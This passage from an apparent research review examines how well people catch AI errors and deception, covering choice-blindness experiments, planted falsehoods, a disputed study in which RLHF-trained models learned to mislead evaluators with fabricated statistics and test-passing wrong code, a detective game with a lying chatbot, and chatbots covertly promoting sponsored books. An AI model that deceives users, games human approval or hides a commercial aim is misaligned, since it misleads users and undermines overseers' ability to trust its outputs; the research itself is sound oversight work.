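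The judge may agree with people more often than they agree with each other because it is less erratic than a person. Suppose that every excerpt has a typical verdict, and that each person gives it 84% of the time, independently of everyone else. Two people then agree 0.84² + 0.16² = 73% of the time, which is about what the tables in the persona study report. A judge that always gave the typical verdict would agree with each person 84% of the time, whether that verdict was right or wrong. A judge that usually gave it, and varied less than one person does, could be expected to reach the 80% in the tables, so that figure isn't evidence that the judge is better at the task or catches contradictions that people miss.

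This distinction may not matter for some faults. There may be no better standard for whether a character still sounds depressed than what most people would say, and by that standard a less noisy judge is more accurate. But whether a chatbot recommended May and later April is a matter of fact, and most readers could miss it. To find out who detects such contradictions more accurately, researchers would have to plant them in the transcripts, so that they knew the right answers without relying on anyone's judgment.

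Some of the judge's mistakes are visible without an answer key because its verdicts conflict with its own explanations. The persona study prints sample conversations with these explanations. In one lesson, all five of the student's lines fitted the character's description according to the judge's explanations, but its final answer for three of them was "yes", meaning a contradiction, and the conversation scored 0.4. In another lesson, the explanations described three of the five lines as contradicting the description, but the conversation scored a perfect 1.0. These few examples can't show how common such errors were.

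When people agree well enough to serve as the reference, the judge can look worse than they do. Luo and Laban first tested their judge on conversations in which echoing was common. It caught 86% of the echoing conversations, and 97% of its flags were correct. They then stopped the echoing by changing how each model received the conversation history. Their annotators found no cases in any of the nine pairings of models, but the judge still flagged between 3% and 24% of conversations, depending on the pairing. Because the base rate was now zero by the annotators' standard, every flag was a false alarm.

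A model judge can also agree closely with people overall and still flag problems more readily than they do. In Kamoi and colleagues' study, the judge's counts of turns with unclear intent correlated with people's at 0.67, but it marked 42 such turns where a typical annotator marked about 10. Judges also don't always agree with people better than people agree with each other. In Tiwari's study, the nine people agreed closely with one another but poorly with both small model judges.

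### When nobody says to look

The most direct test of whether people notice a switch without being prompted comes from research on choice blindness, in which people fail to notice that their choice has been secretly swapped and then justify the swapped option. Johansson and colleagues demonstrated this in 2005 by asking people to choose between two faces and sometimes secretly replacing the chosen face with the rejected one. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) reports that people detected only 13% of the swaps at the time and gave detailed, confident reasons for choices they had never made.

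Wu repeated the experiment with AI replies. Fifty people recruited online each read 20 short exchanges with a chatbot and chose the better of two possible replies for each one. Companies collect the same kind of judgment to train their models. After ten of the 20 choices, participants saw one reply on its own on a new page and were asked to explain their choice. On four of those ten pages, the reply shown was the one they had just rejected, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one."

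Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9%. Thirty-nine of the 50 participants missed all four of their swaps, so the 18 detections came from the other 11. Participants' explanations for missed swaps were about as long as those for genuine choices and took about as much time to write.

Wu sorted the explanations by which reply they drew on:

| What the explanation drew on | Number | Example |
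|---|---:|---|
| An objection that this was the wrong reply | 18 | "This is not the answer I selected" |
| The reply the participant had really chosen | 69 | "It went into further details on what Columbus wanted to do" |
| The swapped reply | 42 | "It provides a clear list of steps" |
| Neither, only general praise | 71 | "Good response. I like it" |

The 42 explanations based on the swapped reply are the clearest cases of choice blindness. One participant read two answers about why Lucifer is called the "morning star" and chose the one that mentioned the planet Venus. The next page showed the rejected answer, which falsely said that Lucifer is itself a planet and the brightest object in the night sky apart from the moon and the sun. The participant missed the swap, praised this answer as "specific and accurate", and cited the claim about brightness as the reason.

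The 69 explanations that matched the original choice are harder to interpret. Wu takes them as a sign of implicit detection, meaning that participants kept some memory of their original choice even though they didn't report a swap. A simpler possibility is that they explained their choice from memory and barely read the new page, in which case they hadn't detected the swap at all.

After the task, a questionnaire gave participants another chance to mention the swaps. Altogether, 40% of participants showed some awareness of them, either then or during the task. Nine people described the swaps in the questionnaire but hadn't objected to any when they happened. Even the people who described the swaps afterwards hadn't objected to most of their own. They may have noticed at the time and blamed a glitch, or realised only when asked. As in Nartker and colleagues' experiments on vision, people reported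 something when asked later that they hadn't reported unprompted.

The 9% measures how often people reported a swap, and more of them may have noticed one. Wu counted a swap as detected only if the participant explicitly said that the displayed reply wasn't the one they had chosen. Participants who only criticised the reply counted as having missed the swap. Wu also cites research on pupil size suggesting that some people register a swap without reporting it.

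Participants in the experiment couldn't see the two replies side by side when they explained their choice, and the page didn't label the reply as A or B, so they had to rely on memory. Wu points out that professional annotation platforms often keep both replies on the screen. Chat users can also scroll up to an earlier answer. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how well people compare two texts in front of them. It is more relevant to a user who returns to a subject after a long digression, as the gardener did. To notice that early April contradicted mid-May, she would have to remember the earlier answer or be suspicious enough to look for it.

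The participants may also have had little reason to remember their choices. They agreed with the dataset's existing preference labels only 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Many choices were probably between similarly good replies to somebody else's question. Wu reports that people detected between a third and a half of the swaps in earlier experiments on their own moral and political attitudes. A user whose chatbot reverses its advice about a medicine or a contract would probably notice more than 9% of the time, though no experiment of this kind has tested that.

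A similar test by Wu on 15 language models shows how much it helps to have the earlier text available. Each model chose a reply and explained why, and the experimenter then calmly claimed it had made the opposite choice. The model's own words were still in its input, and nine of the 15 models accepted the false claim at most 1.5% of the time. When the models had stated their choice without giving reasons, four of them accepted the claim much more often. The rate for DeepSeek-R1 rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. People and models are too different for this to explain the human result, but in both cases detection was worse when there was less to compare the claim with.

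### What people do with a conflict they can see

If people often miss contradictions because they have nothing to compare, showing them the conflicting answers together may help. *One vs. Many* (Lee, Son and colleagues, 2024), an early experiment, tested this with passages from GPT-3.5, a model that ChatGPT used in 2023. The 252 participants first answered which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science, then read one, two or three of the passages. Some passages gave the correct answer, the United Kingdom, and others gave Germany, but the supporting details were otherwise much the same. Participants then answered three questions about what they had read and rated the AI's ability.

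When all the passages gave the same answer, people almost always followed them. Of the 57 participants whose first answer was different, 54 switched to the AI's answer. Nineteen of the 57 had first answered correctly and then read only passages with the wrong answer, Germany, and 18 of them gave up the correct answer.

Conflicting passages made people only slightly more independent. When two of three passages contradicted a participant's first answer and one supported it, 38 of 54 participants (70%) still switched to the majority answer. Of the 16 participants who had been right at first, 11 switched to the wrong country. One participant said they were confident because Germany had come up in two of the three passages. Relying on the majority is risky because a model that makes the same mistake most of the time will produce a wrong majority.

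Participants who saw conflicting passages rated the AI's ability lower. Their raw scores on questions about the text were similar to those of people whose passages agreed, but they did better once the analysis adjusted for other differences, such as how many of the passages were correct. This improvement appeared with two passages but not with three. Lee and colleagues suggest that people given a third passage had more to read and were tempted to count how many passages supported each answer instead of comparing the arguments. The experiment used a single question and a model that is now very old, so it's better evidence about how people handle conflicting answers than about how often they'll encounter them.

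A chatbot can also contradict itself within one reply. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, studied this in an experiment with 308 people. Each participant answered eight yes-or-no or two-option questions with help from "Theta", a fictional AI system whose replies the researchers had prepared with ChatGPT and the search engine Perplexity. Theta was right half the time, but participants didn't know that. Its answers came alone, with an explanation, with three clickable sources, or with both. The researchers measured reliance as the share of participants whose final answer matched Theta's:

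| What came with Theta's answer | Followed a right answer | Followed a wrong answer |
|---|---:|---:|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| An explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| An explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

People followed bare wrong answers more often than bare right ones because of how the researchers chose the questions. To find facts that participants wouldn't already know, they kept only questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered correctly, so the wrong answers tended to sound more plausible. The absolute figures don't carry over to everyday questions, but the differences between the rows are informative.

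Explanations made people more willing to accept Theta's answer whether it was right or wrong, while sources helped them tell right answers from wrong ones. Adding sources to a bare answer raised d-prime from about −0.3 to about 0.15, which is still close to guessing. This counts rejecting a wrong answer as a hit and rejecting a right one as a false alarm. Most participants (189 of 308) never clicked on a source. When Theta was wrong, those who clicked gave the correct answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but didn't click. The people who clicked may have been more careful to begin with, so the links may account for only part of this difference.

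Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted the answer they were meant to support. Theta answered that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its explanation gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. It also answered that skin has a higher percentage of water than the lungs, but its explanation put skin at 64% and lungs at 83%. The third answer was that the platypus is the only mammal that doesn't give birth to live young, but the explanation mentioned echidnas as another.

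These contradictions made participants less likely to follow wrong answers. They followed the wrong answer 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted it, compared with 83.3% when the explanation was consistent. When wrong answers came with no explanation, people followed them about 73% of the time, so a contradiction roughly cancelled the extra persuasion from an explanation. Nineteen participants wrote afterwards that they had disagreed with Theta when it contradicted itself. One worked out that Brazil's share was closer to 50%.

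About seven in ten participants still gave the wrong answer, although each of the three explanations contained the facts needed to correct it. The researchers had expected most people to notice, since the replies were under 180 words and required no special knowledge. They didn't measure noticing separately, so some participants may have missed the contradiction, and others may have seen it but trusted the opening answer. Kim and colleagues warn that contradictions may have little or no effect when they are harder to spot, as in long or technical replies.

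Another weakness of the comparison is that the contradictions arose naturally in just three replies, and those questions may have been easier for other reasons. In addition, none of the explanations for right answers contained a contradiction, so the experiment can't show whether people would have rejected a right answer just as readily because of a slip in its explanation. Without that false alarm rate, it's unclear whether contradictions made people better at telling right answers from wrong ones or only more suspicious.

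In real use, people can also ask the chatbot about a conflict. Before the main experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT while thinking aloud. Those who noticed an inconsistency often asked follow-up questions to resolve it. One participant wanted to know whether Tesla's first car came out before or after Dropbox was founded, and saw ChatGPT change the car's date from 2008 to 2006. The participant reached the correct answer after three more rounds of checking individual facts.

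Follow-up questions helped much less when participants had no particular conflict to resolve. Participants repeated their tasks with suggested follow-ups, such as asking ChatGPT to explain why its answer might be wrong. They changed their final answers in only 3 of 47 cases, each time from wrong to right. In two of those cases, ChatGPT had given the right answer on the second attempt, so the participant only had to accept it.

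## Can people tell a wrong answer from a right one?

Unlike a contradiction, a false answer that is consistent with the rest of the conversation gives the reader no sign that it is wrong, so to catch it they have to know the truth already or look it up.

In most experiments on this ability, researchers collect answers they know to be right or wrong, remove the labels, and ask people to rate each answer or to accept or reject it. Some set a time limit to imitate raters or users in a hurry. Because the mix includes right answers, the researchers can work out a false alarm rate as well as a hit rate. Participants probably catch more errors than they would in ordinary use, because asking about accuracy prompts them to look for errors. They also usually see a far higher share of wrong answers than a current chatbot would give.

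### Slightly false and grossly false answers

Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Fakes of Varying Shades*, had GPT-3.5 write a true answer, a slightly false one and a grossly false one to each of 54 general-knowledge questions. When the question was what colour the sun is when viewed from space, the true answer was white, the slightly false one was pale violet, and the grossly false one was neon green, with the added claim that space agencies had kept this secret. Each of the 419 participants, all in the United States, rated 18 answers, six of each kind, from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate). About half of them saw a warning with every answer that it "may contain inaccurate information about people, places, or facts", modelled on the one ChatGPT displayed at the time.

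| Answer | Average rating, no warning | Average rating, warning | Detected as false, no warning | Detected as false, warning |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| True | 3.98 | 4.00 | – | – |
| Slightly false | 3.29 | 3.13 | 25.3% | 31.8% |
| Grossly false | 2.56 | 2.30 | 48.4% | 57.4% |

Across both groups, people recognised 72.3% of the true answers as true, so the false alarm rate was at most 27.7%. That is close to the hit rate for slight falsehoods, but the ratings show that people could tell slightly false answers from true ones a little. The average rating for slightly false answers stayed above the midpoint of 3, so a typical participant still leaned towards believing them, but was less sure of them than of true answers.

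When asked why they had judged answers to be fabricated, 71% of participants mentioned claims that couldn't be verified, 58% mentioned logical errors, and about as many mentioned a lack of common sense. Judgments based on common sense depend on what the reader already expects, and most people apparently didn't find a violet sun unexpected. Even when answers were as implausible as one that described a neon green sun and a conspiracy, people missed about half of them.

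The warning raised detection by 6 to 9 percentage points and didn't change the ratings of true answers. It seems to have helped people tell false answers from true ones, because if it had only made them more critical, they would have rated the true answers lower too. But warned readers still missed two thirds of the slight falsehoods, and the warning didn't stop people from liking or sharing false answers. It may also work less well on people who have seen it under every reply for a year than on people who see it in a 16-minute survey.

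Nahar and colleagues got GPT-3.5 to invent these falsehoods by presenting the task as a game. Current chatbots rarely produce anything like the neon green sun, so the row for slight falsehoods is more relevant to today's users.

In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) found the same gradient among people with more relevant experience. Twelve people who had taught before checked the scores, from 1 to 5, that an AI system had given to teaching videos for qualities such as factual accuracy and pacing. The instructions told them that the system could be wrong, but not that the researchers had changed some of the scores by two points or more. Participants rejected 29% of the altered scores that were off by two points, 41% of those off by three, and 55% of those off by four, the largest error possible on this scale.

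Overall, the twelve raters caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly rejected 10% of the correct scores, which gives a d-prime of about 1.1. Some of the misses may have been disagreements, because teaching quality is partly a matter of opinion and the raters agreed only moderately when they scored the videos without help.

### Does training on approval make errors harder to catch?

These blind spots matter more if training teaches models to exploit them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common training method, people rate or compare replies, a second model called the reward model learns to predict their judgments, and developers train the chatbot to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. If raters approve of wrong answers that seem right, the chatbot can raise its score by producing such answers.

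Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested how well people judged the output of small models from before and after RLHF, without knowing which was which. In a reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people with experience as teachers, writers, editors or students had three minutes to decide which answer was right, with the passage available. In a programming task, ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could write tests and run it.

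Wen and colleagues trained the reading model in two ways, each with a different reward model. One reward model had learned from people's verdicts on similar arguments, and the other from general preferences between chatbot replies. The researchers had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests in the dataset. They chose this rule because participants in a pilot study had relied on two or three simple tests of their own.

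| Task and source of reward | Evaluators' error rate, before and after training | Wrong answers accepted, before and after training |
|---|---:|---:|
| Reading, verdicts on similar arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training raised the share of answers that people approved by 6.0, 9.4 and 14.3 percentage points respectively, while the share that was correct barely changed. The last column, which Wen and colleagues call the false positive rate, rose by 24.1 points in the first row and 18.3 in the third. The hit rate, as this report uses the term, fell by the same amounts. In the first row, people ended up wrong 58.5% of the time on a question with two options, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

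Lack of effort doesn't explain this. Readers used their full three minutes on both models' answers. Programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them.

Wen and colleagues suggest that training removed the signs people look for when judging whether an answer is wrong. The original reading model often started by defending one answer and ended up with the other. After training, it argued consistently and its fabricated evidence was more convincing. One evaluator approved a wrong answer because the "statement and statistics" supported it, though the model had made up the statistics.

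Wrong programs from the original model typically failed the first test that an evaluator wrote. Some of the trained model's wrong programs passed every test the evaluator wrote, and they were also harder to read, which led evaluators to rely on tests even more. In one comparison, only the trained model's program fooled people, although it passed just 26.8% of the dataset's own tests and the original model's passed 58.3%.

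### The dispute over the training experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, examined the code and concluded that major bugs may account for much of the result. The reward models in the reading task were not given the passage, so they could reward an argument for sounding convincing but couldn't check whether it was right. The model in training was given only the opening of the passage, about a tenth of the average length. In roughly 88% of cases, according to their check using GPT-4o, that opening didn't contain enough information to settle the question. Without that information, the model couldn't learn to answer correctly and could only become more persuasive.

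The programming task had a milder version of the same problem. The training code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions. It also limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code that people find hard to read.

Chandna and colleagues then corrected the reading experiment that used general preferences. They gave the full passage to both the reward model and the model in training, and rewrote the reward model's instructions. They also replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can take in longer texts, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%.

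The newer model or the new instructions could have caused that, so they also ran a version that kept those changes but cut the passages again. Accuracy stayed close to guessing, which suggests that the missing text was the main obstacle to learning. But the pattern they were looking for, rising reward with falling accuracy, didn't return, so the original result seems to have depended on the older model or its instructions as well as on the missing text.

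The original team replied that the flawed reward was part of the design. They said the reward model didn't see the passage because it was meant to imitate real raters, who don't have time to check a long article. They added that truncation is common in popular training software, and that companies with less computing power than the largest laboratories may still have to accept it. They stood by their description of the effect as unintended, because they hadn't prompted the model to deceive people or explicitly rewarded it for doing so. Chandna and colleagues object that the paper doesn't mention either choice, and that a company training a model for real use would treat both as bugs.

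The critique does not invalidate the human measurements. Evaluators had the whole passage, the answers they accepted were wrong, and they accepted more wrong answers after the model was trained. The corrected experiment had no human evaluators and covered only one of the three set-ups. Chandna and colleagues say they would be somewhat surprised if the bugs explained most of the effect on programs. They also accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead.

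The critique does undermine the use of 24 and 18 points as estimates of what ordinary RLHF does to a chatbot. The reading experiments are better evidence for a narrower claim, that people find a model's errors much harder to catch if it learns to persuade without any access to the facts. When the reward model has access to the evidence, training rewards correct answers. A check by Wen and colleagues points the same way, since models they rewarded for actual correctness misled people far less often. The dispute doesn't affect the error rates from before training, which were already high, with evaluators accepting between 41% and 47% of the wrong reading answers and 30% of the wrong programs.

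### People judging answers in their own field

Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, tested how well 86 Python programmers judged model-written assertions, which are lines of code that check whether a function has returned an acceptable result. One function, for example, reports whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than some limit. A model wrote an assertion for it that compared the numbers in pairs but skipped every pair with equal values, when it should only have avoided comparing a list entry with itself. Given a list with two 2s, the function correctly reports a close pair, but the assertion wrongly raises an error.

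The programmers caught 49% of the incorrect assertions (the hit rate) and wrongly rejected 26% of the correct ones (the false alarm rate). This gives a d-prime of about 0.6, well below that of the teachers who checked video scores. The programmers' confidence averaged about 4 out of 5 in both cases, so it couldn't be used to tell which judgments to trust. Comments explaining the assertions didn't help overall. Poor comments made programmers more confident than they were without comments, but their accuracy was lower than with good comments.

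Ten more programmers thought aloud as they worked, and often compared the assertion with the function's documentation clause by clause. An assertion can pass that check and still be wrong, as the one about close pairs does. The assertions came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the experiment was designed so that half of them were wrong, so the result shows how well programmers judge assertions, not how often today's models make this mistake.

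Scholars can overlook errors that they are able to recognise. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), ten experts assessed a model's answers to scholarly questions. Without guidance, only one to three of them mentioned any given type of fabrication. They rarely caught invented citation details, and then only by chance, as when one expert noticed a mistake in their own name. When given a list of possible errors to check for, five of the ten found such details. The list may also have led them to report errors that weren't there.

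Doctors have done better when they could compare the text with a patient or a record. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, an audit of 50 drafts found one fabrication, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians removed it, and the one who didn't was the least experienced. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports a randomised trial in which general cardiologists found clinically significant fabrications in 6.5% of the responses from AMIE, a medical language model. Doctors overseeing the model usually identified them, and doctors and the model together made fewer errors overall. However, the 6.5% excludes any fabrications that all the cardiologists missed.

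Editing a draft in a hurry seems to be riskier. In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, junior doctors revised summaries of hospital stays that either a model or a physician had drafted. They made over 20% fewer edits to the model's drafts. Senior doctors then rated the revised model drafts as containing more fabrications than the revised physician drafts, by about one point on a ten-point scale. Most of the fabrications were minor, and the senior doctors attributed many to awkward language or events in the wrong order.

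Noticing a fault doesn't always change what an expert does. The teachers in Dong and colleagues' study rated planted errors clearly lower than correct scores, but they revised their own ratings about as rarely for the errors (21% of the time) as for the correct scores (17%). When the model gave a biased answer in *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians tended to rate it neutrally or poorly, but their own diagnoses often stayed the same or got worse. The estimates are too imprecise to show how large this effect is.

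### Experience, time and tools

The clearest figures on the effect of experience come from medical imaging rather than chatbots. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. A wrong suggestion cut the accuracy of inexperienced readers from 79.7% to 19.8%, and that of very experienced readers from 82.3% to 45.5%, a drop more than a third smaller.

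The experience has to be in the right subject, though. One of the biology videos in Dong and colleagues' study wrongly placed the copying of DNA in prophase I, an early stage of the cell division that produces eggs and sperm. DNA is copied before division begins. The AI system caught the mistake, but all 12 teachers accepted the explanation as essentially correct when they watched the video without help, and one said they didn't know enough to judge.

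People don't always know when they lack the knowledge to judge an answer. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) found that when a chatbot's answer was wrong, users who considered themselves more familiar with the topic were less accurate. Users who trusted chatbots more were also less accurate, which fits other evidence that people overestimate how accurate models are.

Experts disagree about what counts as an error in the hardest material. *IMProofBench* (2025), a benchmark of research-level mathematics, had several people grade the same AI-written proofs from 0 to 3. They gave the same grade 56.2% of the time, with a kappa of 0.40, although 89.6% of the grades were within a point. They agreed reasonably well on whether a proof succeeded, but less well on what was wrong with failed proofs. A study that measures people against one expert's verdict may therefore count some correct judgements as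 mistakes because the expert was wrong.

More time should help when people can check the text. Groups of three to five readers with no time limit set the correct answers for Wen and colleagues' reading task, which suggests that the three-minute limit caused much of the difficulty. But more time is of little use to someone who has already checked the wrong thing and been satisfied. The programmers in Kaufman and colleagues' experiment took 45 to 60 minutes over ten assertions and still missed half of the incorrect ones.

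People can still miss a wrong answer when they can run a program or ask another chatbot. Running a program helps only if a test reaches the fault, and evaluators mostly wrote simple tests. In *Who Thinks First?* (2026), 398 people judged passages, some of them flawed, with help from one of three chatbot designs. Their accuracy was between 62% and 66% with all three designs. People using a standard chatbot detected about half of the flaws, and misidentified the type of error in about a fifth of the ones they detected.

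### Do better models leave errors that are harder to see?

The errors that remain after training will probably be harder for people to catch, because developers are most likely to find and train away the gross errors that people notice most easily. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) makes this argument about AI systems that do research. If people review the work and developers train on their reviews, the remaining errors will resemble those that people miss, and further training could make them even harder to spot. Wen and colleagues' study provides an example, since training left wrong programs that passed the evaluators' own tests.

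*Flow-by-Flow* (2026), an argument about how to supervise AI output, cites evidence that human inspectors miss a disproportionate share of rare targets. When wrong answers are rare, each flag is also less likely to be correct, even if inspectors are just as good at telling wrong answers from right ones. With the teachers' hit and false alarm rates, only 8% of flags would be correct if 2% of the answers were wrong, which would give people some reason to stop flagging.

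People may also have less to add when a model is very accurate. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes two studies of people overseeing such a model. In the second, participants had extended time to check facts and unrestricted internet search. Those who also had structured assistance did no better overall than those who simply consulted the model.

None of these experiments directly tested whether the errors that remain in newer models are harder to see, by giving the same people natural errors from an older model and a newer one and comparing the share they caught. Nahar and colleagues and Dong and colleagues planted their errors, and Wen and colleagues used small models that are now old. The evidence is therefore indirect, and consists of the difference in detection between gross and subtle errors, the effects of rarity, and a training experiment whose effect size is in dispute.

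Errors that are harder to spot can still do less harm in total if there are fewer of them. Suppose a model's error rate falls from 10% to 2%, and the share of errors its users catch falls from 50% to 25%. Out of 1,000 answers, the number of uncaught errors drops from 50 to 15. The gain disappears if people respond by using the model much more. *Flow-by-Flow* gives the example of an agency that reviews applications. If AI triples the number of applications and better screening halves the agency's error rate, the agency will approve 50% more harmful applications than before.

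## Can people tell when a chatbot is deceiving them?

Someone who can't check an answer may still suspect the motives of whoever gave it. People often judge each other this way, and psychologists have spent decades measuring how accurately they do it.

### How well people detect each other's lies

People who judge statements as true or false without outside evidence are right about 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2025) takes this figure from a 2006 review by Bond and DePaulo. If half the statements are lies and the judge calls half of all the statements lies, 54% corresponds to a d-prime of only about 0.2.

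People are poor at telling lies from truth, partly because most cues are only weakly associated with lying, as Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026) note in *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*. They add that people also rely on behaviour such as gestures and expressions, which is among the least informative evidence. Some research instead finds that people mostly use valid cues, but that these are too weak to help much.

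The communication researcher Timothy Levine's truth-default theory concerns the criterion instead. According to the theory, people are usually honest and passively believe what they hear. Someone who believed everything would catch no lies, but would seldom be wrong in daily life because most statements are honest. In an experiment where half the statements are lies, the same person would score 50%. The theory therefore predicts that people judge truths more accurately than lies. It also holds that the best ways to catch a lie are evidence and confessions, which most people in these experiments can't get.

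Markowitz and Levine (2026), in *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, tested whether theories of deception would help language models judge human lies. Four models judged 700 statements, including court testimony and hotel reviews, and were right 54.6% of the time. When they could consult the main writings on one of seven theories, accuracy was 54.5%. The choice of theory did change how often the models judged statements true. They called 88.1% of statements true with truth-default theory, but only 32.2% with a theory that liars avoid checkable details.

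Programs trained on labelled examples detect lies better than people do. Pfründer and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 3,653 such programs, whose accuracy averaged 74.4%. The wording of a lie therefore often contains some information that people don't use.

### Why these cues may not transfer to a machine

Many supposed signs of lying come from the liar's body and emotions, and a text chat shows neither. Others come from effort. People may find it harder to invent a story than to remember one, and the strain can cause inconsistencies. A language model produces true and false sentences the same way, token by token, so we have no reason to expect signs of strain in the false ones.

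Detail is a better cue in people, because accounts of real events tend to contain more sensory and contextual information than invented ones. But a chatbot has never stayed in the hotel it describes, whether or not the description is accurate, and it can supply as much detail as the user wants. Checkable details aren't a sign of honesty either, since models invent citations that even experts rarely recognise as fake.

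Pfründer and colleagues found that a language model can easily add signs of honesty to a lie. They asked people and a model, Llama 3.3, to rewrite personal stories so that a program trained to detect lies would change its verdict. The model made 90.6% of lies pass as true, and people 52.7%. The model made only 4.2% of true stories pass as lies, and people 52.2%. Pfründer and colleagues conclude that the model made generic changes that signal truth, whichever verdict it was asked to produce. A program judged the stories, so the experiment doesn't show how convincing people would have found the lies.

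A deceptive chatbot might still have signs of its own, which people have had little chance to learn.

### The RogueAI game

Candussio, Ballarin and colleagues (2026), in *RogueAI*, looked for such signs with a detective game that visitors to an Italian science festival played over three days. The player questions two chatbots about an offence, knowing that one of them is guilty and may lie about it. The three scenarios involve an offensive email sent from the festival's account, the theft of a university's bank passwords, and a villain impersonating a superhero. The player can ask each chatbot up to four questions and then has to "shut off" one of them.

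Both chatbots used GPT-4.1, and neither had access to the other's conversation. The software assigned the roles at random. Its instructions required the innocent chatbot to tell the truth and allowed, but did not require, the guilty one to lie, so a player couldn't count on any particular answer being false.

Players identified the deceptive chatbot in 235 of 415 completed games, or 56.6%. In a forced choice like this, d-prime is √2 × z(0.566), or about 0.24, which is close to the 0.2 for human lies. The margin of error is about five percentage points, so players probably did better than guessing, but not by much. This was despite the game telling them that one chatbot was deceptive, which removed the truth default.

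Accuracy was 59.9% in the email scenario, 55.4% in the password scenario and 46.7% in the superhero scenario, in which the deceptive chatbot had to keep up a false identity as well as lie about facts. These differences could be due to chance.

Asking more questions didn't help. Players who used all eight were right 56.4% of the time, though they may have had harder games, since players chose when to stop. None of the common tactics clearly helped either. In about 65% of games, players asked both chatbots much the same questions, but winners did this only slightly more often than losers. Players who asked about specific facts, such as access logs, were right 52.8% of the time, compared with 59.5% for the rest.

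In 37.1% of games the player accused a chatbot directly, such as by saying it was lying. These players were right 50.6% of the time, compared with 60.2% for those who made no accusation. Candussio and colleagues suggest that the accusers had already made up their minds, and that an accusation gave the chatbot a chance to deny it convincingly. An accusation was unlikely to produce a confession, because both chatbots had instructions never to reveal their roles. But a gap this large would arise by chance about 6% of the time, and players may have made accusations because they were already stuck.

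### Why a simple classifier did better

The deceptive chatbot did write differently from the truthful one. Its answers were slightly shorter, averaging 70.7 words compared with 75.1. It used hedges such as "perhaps" or "I think" in 29.8% of its answers, compared with 16.6% for the truthful chatbot, and asked the player questions three times as often.

Candussio and colleagues trained a simple statistical classifier to pick the deceptive chatbot from how the two chatbots differed on these measures and in their use of ellipses. It was right in 75.6% of games (a d-prime of about 1.0). Asking the player questions in return was the strongest clue. Length was the weakest, but always choosing the chatbot that used fewer words would still have been right in 60.8% of games.

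The comparison is not quite fair to the players. The researchers fitted the formula to games with known answers before scoring it on other games from the same set, whereas players learned who was guilty only after giving their verdict. A fairer test would let people study labelled games first, or tell them to watch for evasive answers. The word-count rule needs no training, but the researchers chose it after seeing that deceptive answers were shorter. The rule also beat the players by only 17 games out of 415, which could be due to chance.

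The instructions may also have created the main clue. If the detective asked how the email was sent, the guilty chatbot was supposed to "divert without giving a direct answer", and the other two scenarios had similar instructions. Responding with a question is an obvious way to do that. The classifier may therefore have detected a chatbot following instructions to be evasive, and a chatbot told to lie outright might not have shown the same clue.

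The result also comes from one model, three stories and a festival crowd whose ages and experience with chatbots nobody recorded. The players missed useful information in these conversations, but the gap of 19 percentage points doesn't measure a general limit on human judgement, and the clues may not apply to other kinds of deception.

### Noticing a hidden aim

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested what people notice when, as is normal outside a game, nobody has told them that a chatbot may be working against them. They had 2,012 regular readers of e-books choose a book from a real catalogue, using either a search page or a chatbot that ran on one of five leading models of the time. The software had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Afterwards, participants said whether they had perceived any bias or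 promotion and, if so, which books it had favoured.

| How participants shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Reported bias | Share of books they named that were sponsored |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Search page listing sponsored books first | 22.4% | 11.7% | 24.4% |
| Chatbot listing sponsored books first | 26.8% | 10.7% | 37.6% |
| Chatbot told to promote them | 61.2% | 22.3% | 80.1% |
| Chatbot told to promote them and hide it | 40.7% | 14.6% | 68.0% |
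| Chatbot told to promote them, with labels and a warning | 55.5% | 39.9% | 87.3% |

The chatbot in the third row more than doubled the share of people who picked a sponsored book, yet over three quarters of them reported no bias. When the chatbot also had to hide its aim, it was less persuasive, but reports of bias fell to a level statistically indistinguishable from that in the first two rows.

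Those two rows give a rough false alarm rate of 11%. The order of the books favoured the sponsored ones, so a complaint wasn't strictly wrong. But most of the books people named weren't sponsored, which suggests that many people were voicing a general suspicion. Measured against the chatbot that only changed the order, d-prime was about 0.5 for active promotion and 0.2 for hidden promotion.

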